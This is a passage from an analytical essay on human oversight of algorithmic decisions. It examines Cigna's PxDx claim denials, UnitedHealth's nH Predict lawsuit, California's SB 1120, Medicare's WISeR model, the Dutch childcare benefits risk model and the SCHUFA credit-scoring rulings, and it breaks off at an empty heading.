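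Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

The numbers come from Cigna's own records, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the monthly scorecards counted denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them, but it called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims the system approved, so the figures do not give a denial rate.

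More broadly, Cigna defends PxDx as a simple sorting tool. The company told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that nobody is denied care because reviews happen after treatment. The Hospitalist reported that when two members in California sued, Cigna again said it used technology to verify coding.

PxDx does seem to have been simple. Unlike a neural network, it used a list matching tests to illnesses, which a doctor could easily understand. But two of the doctors said that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information about the patient, such as race and gender. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The coding defence is also hard to reconcile with the letters Cigna sent, which gave a medical reason.

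Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these letters about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. It said the test was not "medically necessary", although the result had confirmed the deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled in his favor, and Cigna paid. The second doctor evidently consulted the records and still gave a poor reason, so giving doctors more time for each case would not have prevented every error.

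Cigna denied claims in batches to save money. A traditional denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna used to pay for these tests without reviewing the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test even though the presentation also predicted "a negative customer experience".

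The requirement for a doctor's review had protected patients, perhaps unintentionally, by making small claims too expensive to be worth denying. Batch signing removed that protection, although each letter still carried a doctor's name.

The California lawsuit accuses Cigna of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. No court has ruled that PxDx broke the law. In its *Minute Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members, and gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request.

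### nH Predict and the date of discharge

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns patients who were still receiving care. The tool comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that he had the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that software made the decision.

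According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and required employees to follow its "rigid criteria" or lose their jobs. They also say that when patients won an appeal, the company immediately denied coverage again, and that it paid the few claims that came near the end of the appeals process so that no case reached a final decision.

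According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target worked as reported, staff had to treat the prediction as an instruction, which makes the tool similar to the hiring software that Lee and colleagues classed as a manager.

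UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different workflow, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the dates when they will review whether a patient still qualifies, though they can choose other dates.

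Even on this account, the tool affects how often someone asks whether coverage should end. Suppose each review has a 3% chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient with two reviews during a stay faces a risk of about 6%, and one with five about 14%. The prediction would therefore influence the number of denials even if the medical directors judged every case without seeing it. Medicare requires periodic assessments, and planning a discharge early can help a patient get home safely, so using a prediction for scheduling is not improper in itself. But it matters a great deal whether the coordinators were free to ignore it.

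The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate", is also an allegation, and it is misleading. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. But Potter reports that, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Successful appeals would then be about 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from that figure to nearly 100%, because the patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases or just more energy to fight. An appeal can also succeed because the patient's doctor sends new records. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that some of the data appear to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market.

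### The claims that survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and for breaches of state insurance statutes. Federal law regulates how Medicare Advantage plans decide on coverage, and it overrides state law on that subject. A court could not decide whether the denials were reasonable under state law without ruling on how the plans made their coverage decisions.

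The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. Both rest on a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents telling members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. Tunheim did not need to consult the Medicare rules to consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise.

None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which patients must normally do before suing. Tunheim waived the requirement. He reasoned that patients who lose care during recovery may suffer harm that later payment cannot repair, and that the alleged cycle of new denials and late payments would make a final decision almost impossible to get. At that stage he had to treat the allegations as true, so he did not decide whether they were.

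The contract claims let the plaintiffs sue, but an insurer could remove the sentence about physicians from next year's documents, and its new members could no longer make this argument. Federal rules on who may deny care would still apply, but patients would depend on the government to enforce them.

In the lawsuit, the *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires a reluctant UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the goals of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce material on its internal AI Review Board, on government investigations and on how it evaluated and paid the care coordinators and medical directors. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data. This division seems sensible because the coordinators' performance targets could reveal more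 about their freedom to disagree with nH Predict than the code would.

The same order cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived together with its software, so the timing of the increase does not show which of them caused it.

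UnitedHealth called the allegations "unfounded" in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). It repeated its denials in its answer of September 2026, where it also noted that the court had not certified a class. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class certification and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September postponed the plaintiffs' expert evidence and required both sides to propose new deadlines for other steps. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced a doctor's judgement.

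### California's rule that a clinician must decide

California responded to systems like these with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers state-regulated health plans and insurers, and the companies that review requests for them, when they use AI, an algorithm or other software to judge medical necessity.

The software must take account of the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group. It must not discriminate unlawfully or replace health care providers' decisions. Insurers must describe its use and oversight in their written policies, review its performance periodically and let the regulator inspect it.

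Under the central provision, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file does not meet this standard. But California had long required a competent licensed professional to make such denials, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case say that PxDx rejected their claims anyway. The new law's main additions are a clearer account of what the professional must consider and a power to inspect the software. It sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how often their doctors disagree with the software.

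The penalties fall on the insurer rather than the doctor who signs. The Department of Managed Health Care can impose administrative penalties on a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. The Department of Insurance enforces parallel rules for the insurers it oversees. Unlike most of the orders over invented citations, these rules penalise the party that sets the pace of work. However, the regulator has to discover the violation first, and a denial letter does not show how long the doctor spent on it.

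California's law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived there. Tunheim held that federal law overrides state statutes on how Medicare Advantage plans evaluate claims, and his reasoning seems to apply to this one too. It is also unclear whether the ban on software that delays or denies care would cover a tool that only suggests when to hold the next review.

### Medicare's WISeR model

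The federal government is testing a similar arrangement in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny a request.

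It makes sense to spend the clinicians' time on refusals, because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from the care they prevent. Although it adjusts the payments for quality, the clinician who is supposed to protect the patient still works for a company that earns more when spending falls.

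Medicare cannot tell from the number of refusals whether the human review works. A low number could mean the clinicians corrected the software or doctors stopped asking for the services, and a high number could mean the programme found real waste. Medicare would also need to know how often clinicians rejected the software's proposed refusals, how long their reviews took, and whether independent reviewers agreed with their decisions.

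### What review time can measure

The time spent on a case can prove that a review did not happen, since nobody can open a file, read a history and weigh a treating doctor's recommendation in 1.2 seconds. A longer time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. Regulators would need the time for every case, because an average can hide cases signed without review. A doctor who signs 99 cases in a second each and spends 20 minutes on the hundredth averages 13 seconds.

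A legal minimum review time would make batch signing impossible. At five minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. But denying claims might still save insurers money. If a medical director costs $150 an hour, five minutes costs $12.50, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test, so some insurers would pay doctors to wait out the five minutes. A fixed minimum would also waste time on obvious cases, such as duplicate claims, unless the law limited it to denials for medical reasons.

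Published override rates would expose the most extreme cases, such as doctors who approve all 300,000 denials the software proposes. But a low rate is as ambiguous here as it was for the hypothetical reviewer of 1,000 cases, and an insurer could raise its rate by having doctors overturn a few denials of inexpensive claims. Reversals on appeal provide an outside check, but only for denials that patients appeal.

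A regulator could estimate what share of each insurer's denials are wrong by auditing a random sample. Each year, independent doctors would review the full records of 400 denials from each insurer, including those that nobody appealed. That sample would be large enough for an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. The doctors would sometimes disagree about medical necessity, but the result would still be far more informative than a 90% reversal rate among the 0.2% who appeal.

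### Who pays for a wrong denial

The doctor's signature does little for accountability in these cases. The patient learns the doctor's name, but did not hire the doctor and usually cannot question them. Courts fine lawyers who sign briefs they have not checked, but a medical director's signature seems mainly to satisfy the rule that a doctor must decide. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would have difficulty complying with state law, yet Cigna's legal department had approved the system. The doctors also do not fit Elish's moral crumple zone very well, since that term describes people who are blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely control, and hardly anyone has blamed these doctors.

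Liability for the insurer would reach the people who decide how many cases a doctor signs. How large it needs to be depends on how few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A congressional letter to the company, reported in a later ProPublica article, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for another group of its denials. If that rate also applied to PxDx, an insurer that denied a $350 claim would expect to pay

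0.05 × 0.80 × $350 = $14.

Denying the claim would save the insurer $336 on average, before the cost of handling appeals and losing annoyed customers. If the insurer pays only when a patient appeals and wins, it would have to owe 25 times the value of the claim, or $8,750, in each of those cases for the denial to save nothing. Paying the original bill late, as Cigna did for van Terheyden, falls far short of that.

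Class actions can work around the low appeal rate because they cover people who never complained. In the nH Predict case, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance, given the company's conduct. Under that measure, every member who paid for decisions by doctors and did not get them could have a claim, whatever care they needed. In its defence, UnitedHealth has invoked the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. Federal law also limits most members of employer health plans to recovering the benefit itself, so wrongly denying their claims generally costs the insurer little more than the original claim.

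If penalties were large, insurers would approve some useless or harmful care to avoid them, and premiums would rise. That is a reason to apply the penalty to denials that an independent doctor finds unjustified after reading the file, and to increase it when, according to the insurer's log, its own doctor never opened the file.

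## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out benefit applications that were likely to contain errors. Officials then reviewed those applications and decided whether the family kept its money. In the same period, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and drove some of them into bankruptcy. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scandal has become a standard example of harm caused by an algorithm, although the model was only one of its causes.

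The Dutch officials opened the files they were sent, whereas a medical director at an American insurer could sign a denial without doing so. But nobody told the officials why a file had been sent to them.

### How the model chose cases

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. The authority pays it in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so an unnoticed error grows into a debt. Officials wanted a model that would catch errors before that happened, and they used it for rent benefit as well. They also had fraud in mind when they built the model in 2013, around the time of an outcry over a criminal group that had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

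Staff trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Each month it scored every application awaiting a decision from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary responsible for benefits, told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter of 26 November, that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials were given as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to review. From 2014 to 2019 they reviewed about 360 childcare cases a month, while some 583,000 households received the benefit.

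The model used several dozen inputs, including income, benefit debts, whether the parent was single, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Another input was how long ago the applicant's citizen number had become active, which was meant to show how long they had lived in the Netherlands. Until October 2018, the model also used whether the applicant was Dutch, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score on its own.

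*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from 2022, compares the parents whose applications officials reviewed with everyone who received childcare benefit.

| Averages for 2015–2019, except where stated | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
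| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Age of citizen number (median) | 2 years | 28 years |

These percentages imply that a non-Dutch parent was about six times as likely to face a review as a Dutch one. The nationality input cannot explain the whole difference. Analysts dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions, but 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants in a sample month of 2019 were still non-Dutch, compared with under 5% of the rest. Other inputs, such as the age of the citizen number, probably had much the same effect.

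The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated after a tip in 2017. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, concluded that the nationality input was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority could have used a more precise input, such as whether a foreign parent's residence status entitled them to the benefit. The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty, which treats nationality as part of ethnicity, calls the model racial profiling.

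The regulator's narrower finding seems better supported for the model itself, since the input did not distinguish between foreigners. The evidence of prejudice is stronger for searches that officials made without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, and some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

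### What the officials knew

Amnesty found that officials received no information about why an application had a high score. It based this on a report by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which supports the finding. The regulator concluded that the reviewing official could not see which inputs had produced the score, and quoted the tax authority's written admission that the official does not know why the system selects a case. All the evidence therefore comes from the tax authority, which had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission.

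Amnesty's finding slightly understates the problem, because Van Huffelen wrote in her letter that the officials did not know the score either. They received a file and tested it against the legal requirements.

Hiding the score has an advantage, because a score officials have not seen cannot anchor their judgment. Radiologists who read a scan first also avoid this anchoring, but they see the AI's mark afterwards, whereas the Dutch officials never learned what the model had reacted to.

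### From a score to a debt

In a hypothetical case, a single parent's childcare costs €10,400 a year. The benefit covers 96% of that, or €9,984, and she pays the remaining €416. She asks for more hours of childcare, and the model gives her request a high risk score.

Amnesty describes an immediate suspension of payments at this point. But according to Van Huffelen, new applicants waited, sometimes for several months, while existing recipients kept their old amount and only the increase was on hold. This parent would be an existing recipient.

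The official then writes to ask for evidence. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a later government analysis, covers all 26,054 childcare reviews that followed selection by the model from 2014 to 2019. Officials sent letters in 18,306 of these reviews and received no evidence in 7,946. They usually sent no reminder. In 6,699 cases they stopped the benefit after sending a letter but no reminder. Some parents had sent their documents, but the authority lost them or failed to record them properly.

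| Result of the review | Childcare cases |
|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 7% |

Officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of cases, so they were not simply confirming the model's flags. The other 63% included cases where parents never replied, stopped the benefit themselves during the review, or had a trivial fault in their paperwork, so not all of them were errors that the model had correctly predicted.

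Suppose this parent can prove that she paid only €300 of her €416. Van Huffelen explained in a second letter, dated 8 December 2021, that until October 2019 officials could treat the whole application as unjustified because of a shortfall like this (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The authority could then demand all €9,984.

A parent who could not pay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, unless the authority had labelled the debt a result of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty, the authority applied that label by default to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, without checking their intent. About a tenth of the 20,022 parents in the analysis received the label after their review, though not necessarily because of the review. Parents with the label could face forced collection that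 took no account of what they needed to live on.

She could object to the decision and then go to court. Only 1,619 of the reviews led to an objection, and 206 led to an appeal. An objection took 118 days on average, and an appeal took another 292. Amnesty reports that parents who asked what evidence was missing were often "met with silence". As a result, many had to argue against a decision without knowing the reason for it.

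Her review could also affect other families, because staff used officials' conclusions to retrain the model. If an official stopped a benefit because a letter went unanswered, the application presumably became a training example of an incorrect application. The model would then have learned to select families who struggled with official letters, whether or not they were entitled to the money.

### Harm that did not come from the model

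The model selected this parent's file for an official to review, but the "all or nothing" rule turned a gap of €116 into a debt of €9,984. If the rule had instead paid 96% of the costs she could prove, she would have owed about €111.

That rule was older than the model and did not depend on it. The tax authority read it into the 2005 benefits law, and the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, accepted that reading for years, until October 2019. Before then, an appeal could make up for a lost document but could not change the rule, so even a parent who fully understood the decision had little chance of overturning it.

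The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. This requirement gave it an incentive to demand large repayments, whether or not they were fair.

Many of the victims were families the model had not selected. A separate team investigated childcare providers it suspected of organising fraud, and officials then reviewed the providers' customers. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 such families. According to a study by the consultancy PwC, summarised in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), the model's risk scores helped prompt only a handful of these group investigations.

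Parents selected by the model made up less than a quarter of the scandal's recognised victims. The model selected 20,022 parents between 2014 and 2019, and the state later recognised 4,451 of them as victims. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, and the total grew after that. Some of the 4,451 may have been harmed for reasons unrelated to the model. The government has found no indication that officials treated the model's cases more harshly than other cases they reviewed.

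The model was also part of the problem. A small mistake could cost a family a year's benefit, so the choice of whom to check largely determined who was hurt, and the model selected poor single parents and recent immigrants far more often than others. A fairer rule for handling mistakes would have prevented most of the harm whoever the model selected, while a fairer model would only have spread the same harm more evenly.

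### A suspicion without reasons

An official who is told only that a case is risky can check the case, but not the reasons it was judged risky. An official who was told that the requested childcare hours looked too high for the parent's job could have asked the family for one payslip. Without a reason, officials had to look for anything that might be wrong, and some demanded complete evidence from families over a long period.

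Suppose each monthly payment record has a 2% chance of containing an innocent mistake. An official who asks each honest family for one record will find a mistake in 2% of cases. If the official asks for two years of records, that rises to 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴). Under the all-or-nothing rule, any such mistake could cost the family its whole benefit for the year in which it occurred.

If officials had been given reasons, they could also have objected to the selection itself. A low income and a citizen number issued two years earlier are not errors in an application, and an official who kept seeing them might have asked why they counted. Only the data specialists knew the inputs, and they did not review the files. The government's 2022 analysis concluded that such a model needs regular feedback between officials and data specialists.

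The authority could have explained the model's scores at least partly, even though Amnesty calls the model a black box. Its staff had scorecards that listed each input and its points, and the regulator obtained eight of these scorecards. Van Huffelen objected that the inputs interacted, so nobody could isolate the effect of any one of them over time. While that is a fair warning against reading too much into a single number, it is a weak reason for telling the official nothing, since even a list of the inputs that had added most to the score would have helped.

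Families were in a worse position than the officials. They could contest the decision about their money but not the suspicion that had led to it, and for years they could not find out that the model existed. They also lacked the protection of European law's restriction on decisions made solely by automated means. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the restriction did not apply to the model because an official reviewed every application it selected. The review counted under the law whether or not the official could see the reasons for the selection.

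### Resignations, fines and a closed criminal case

Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, resigned over the affair in December 2019. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials, and in December 2020 published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned the following month, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte, who had been prime minister since 2010, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

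The data protection authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the fine was imposed on the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, as head of the tax authority. In 2022 the regulator imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The ministry paid the fines from public funds and the money went back to the treasury, so the people who had made the decisions paid nothing.

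The tax authority had also misinformed its regulator. In July 2017 it wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Its benefits director admitted in April 2019 that the first statement was incorrect and the second incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The only known penalties in the Dutch case fell on the ministry, whereas American judges have fined and suspended individual lawyers for not being fully candid about a few invented citations.

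Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty International cites. Victims also filed a complaint against several current and former ministers, but no prosecution followed. Dutch law makes such cases difficult because the state is immune and only the government or the lower house of parliament can order the prosecution of a minister for an offence in office.

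### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. The full assessments of who qualified were almost complete by the start of 2026, according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents whose losses were larger can claim more, but this process is slow. Most choose a foundation that listens to their story and then sets an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027.

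The flat payment also led to errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, their payments total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, that real victims waited longer as a result, and that the ministry will not ask for the money back. After years of treating parents as fraudsters on thin evidence, the state had good reason not to demand strict proof, but this meant a longer wait for the parents with the worst losses.

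The state's liability may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about it on 3 December. Separately, the Ministerie van Financiën had left compensation for selection by the model itself undecided in 2023 and was still discussing it in early 2025.

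### Whether anyone was personally responsible

Several politicians lost their posts, but no official, manager or minister appears to have faced a criminal conviction or paid any of the compensation. This is almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the officials who reviewed the files did not become scapegoats. There is a reasonable case for sparing them, since they applied a rule that the highest court had approved to files that someone else had selected for reasons they could not see.

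That excuse is much weaker for their managers, who decided what reviewers could see, how often to send reminders and when to apply the label of gross negligence. Some of the managers had also been warned. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Palmen now runs the compensation scheme as state secretary.

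## The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

In the Dutch scandal, one authority both ran the model and decided the cases, so parents at least knew whom to ask for reasons. In consumer credit, different companies usually do these two jobs. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It sells banks and other businesses a score estimating how likely a person is to pay. When a bank rejects an applicant, it can point to the score, and SCHUFA can reply that it doesn't decide applications.

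### Article 22 and the gap it left

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

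A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the courts call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

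The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind OQ's score to her, because it had not made the decision. The bank might have to explain it, but did not have the information. A bank could perhaps also avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal, even if the employee always followed the score. The judges asked the EU's highest court whether the score itself could count as the decision.

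### When a score is a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

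Creating a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

A bank employee who signs the refusal does not change this result, because the condition about automation now applies to the calculation of the score. The employee matters only if they give other information enough weight that the bank no longer draws strongly on the score. The Dutch benefits model had avoided Article 22 simply because an official reviewed each file. Under the SCHUFA test, it would also matter how far the officials followed the model. They often left the benefit unchanged, so the model might still have fallen outside Article 22.

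The judgment did not ban credit scoring, but an agency whose score counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether an existing German provision on scoring was good enough to provide one, though it repeated their serious doubts about it.

The ruling also depends heavily on a factual finding about how banks use scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the court took this finding from the Wiesbaden judges. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observed that the court did not say when a score stops being decisive, or how anyone could prove it. The same score can count as a decision if the bank refuses applicants automatically, but only as information if the bank studies their payslips. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with, and the applicant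 almost certainly doesn't know either.

### Proving that the lender relied on the score

German courts have disagreed about who must prove how a bank used a credit score. OLG München (2025), a higher regional court, held that someone who wants to stop an agency from scoring them automatically must show specifically that a business based its decision in their case solely, or at least decisively, on the score.

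Three months earlier, a lower court had been more generous to the claimant. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused every time, mostly without reasons. The credit agency argued that she had to prove its scores were decisive, and that its contracts forbade customers to process the scores automatically. The court presumed that businesses which pay for scores rely on them, unless the agency shows otherwise. It thought a bank would review a small loan individually after a bad score only in highly unusual cases. The woman still had to show that a bank had refused a particular application, and the judges went through the list of inquiries with her one by one.

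The Bayreuth approach seems fairer for small loans, because the agency has contracts with the banks and can ask them how they decide. An applicant who has to prove that the bank relied on the score needs the information that the law is supposed to help them get.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned the judgments in four cases in which people had demanded more detail from SCHUFA. The cases go back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the right to details depends on whether a company's contract decision depended on the score. SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now, but *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that the judges strengthened consumers' position on proof.

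The rulings attracted little attention because SCHUFA had introduced a new scoring method in March 2026. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) thinks it dangerous to dismiss them as outdated. As the title suggests, the main weakness of the test is that people cannot use the right to find and correct a problem until a company has turned them down because of it.

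### Germany's new scoring law

A law that took effect on 20 November 2026 may make this dispute less important. The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act gives credit scoring its own conditional exception to Article 22. The text and the official reasons are in the report of parliament's legal affairs committee, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

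Agencies may no longer calculate scores from a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or from sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. On request, they must disclose the data and criteria they used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. As worded, this duty does not require the person to prove that a lender relied on the score. Agencies must keep the information needed for this disclosure for a year. Companies told the government that this retention rule was the main change for them, because some had been deleting such data much sooner.

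People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. According to the official reasons, this right covers only decisions that a company makes itself. A rejected borrower may therefore need to complain to both the bank and the credit agency, because the bank's employee cannot recalculate the score and the agency's employee cannot grant the loan.

The committee's cost estimate shows roughly how much human review it expected. It assumed eight million consumer inquiries a year, with 5% receiving an unfavourable answer and 5% of those answers being challenged, for a total of 20,000 challenges. Handling each one in 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees for the whole industry. Fifteen minutes is far more than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but it has to cover finding the data and writing the reply as well as thinking about the case.

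### What an explanation must contain

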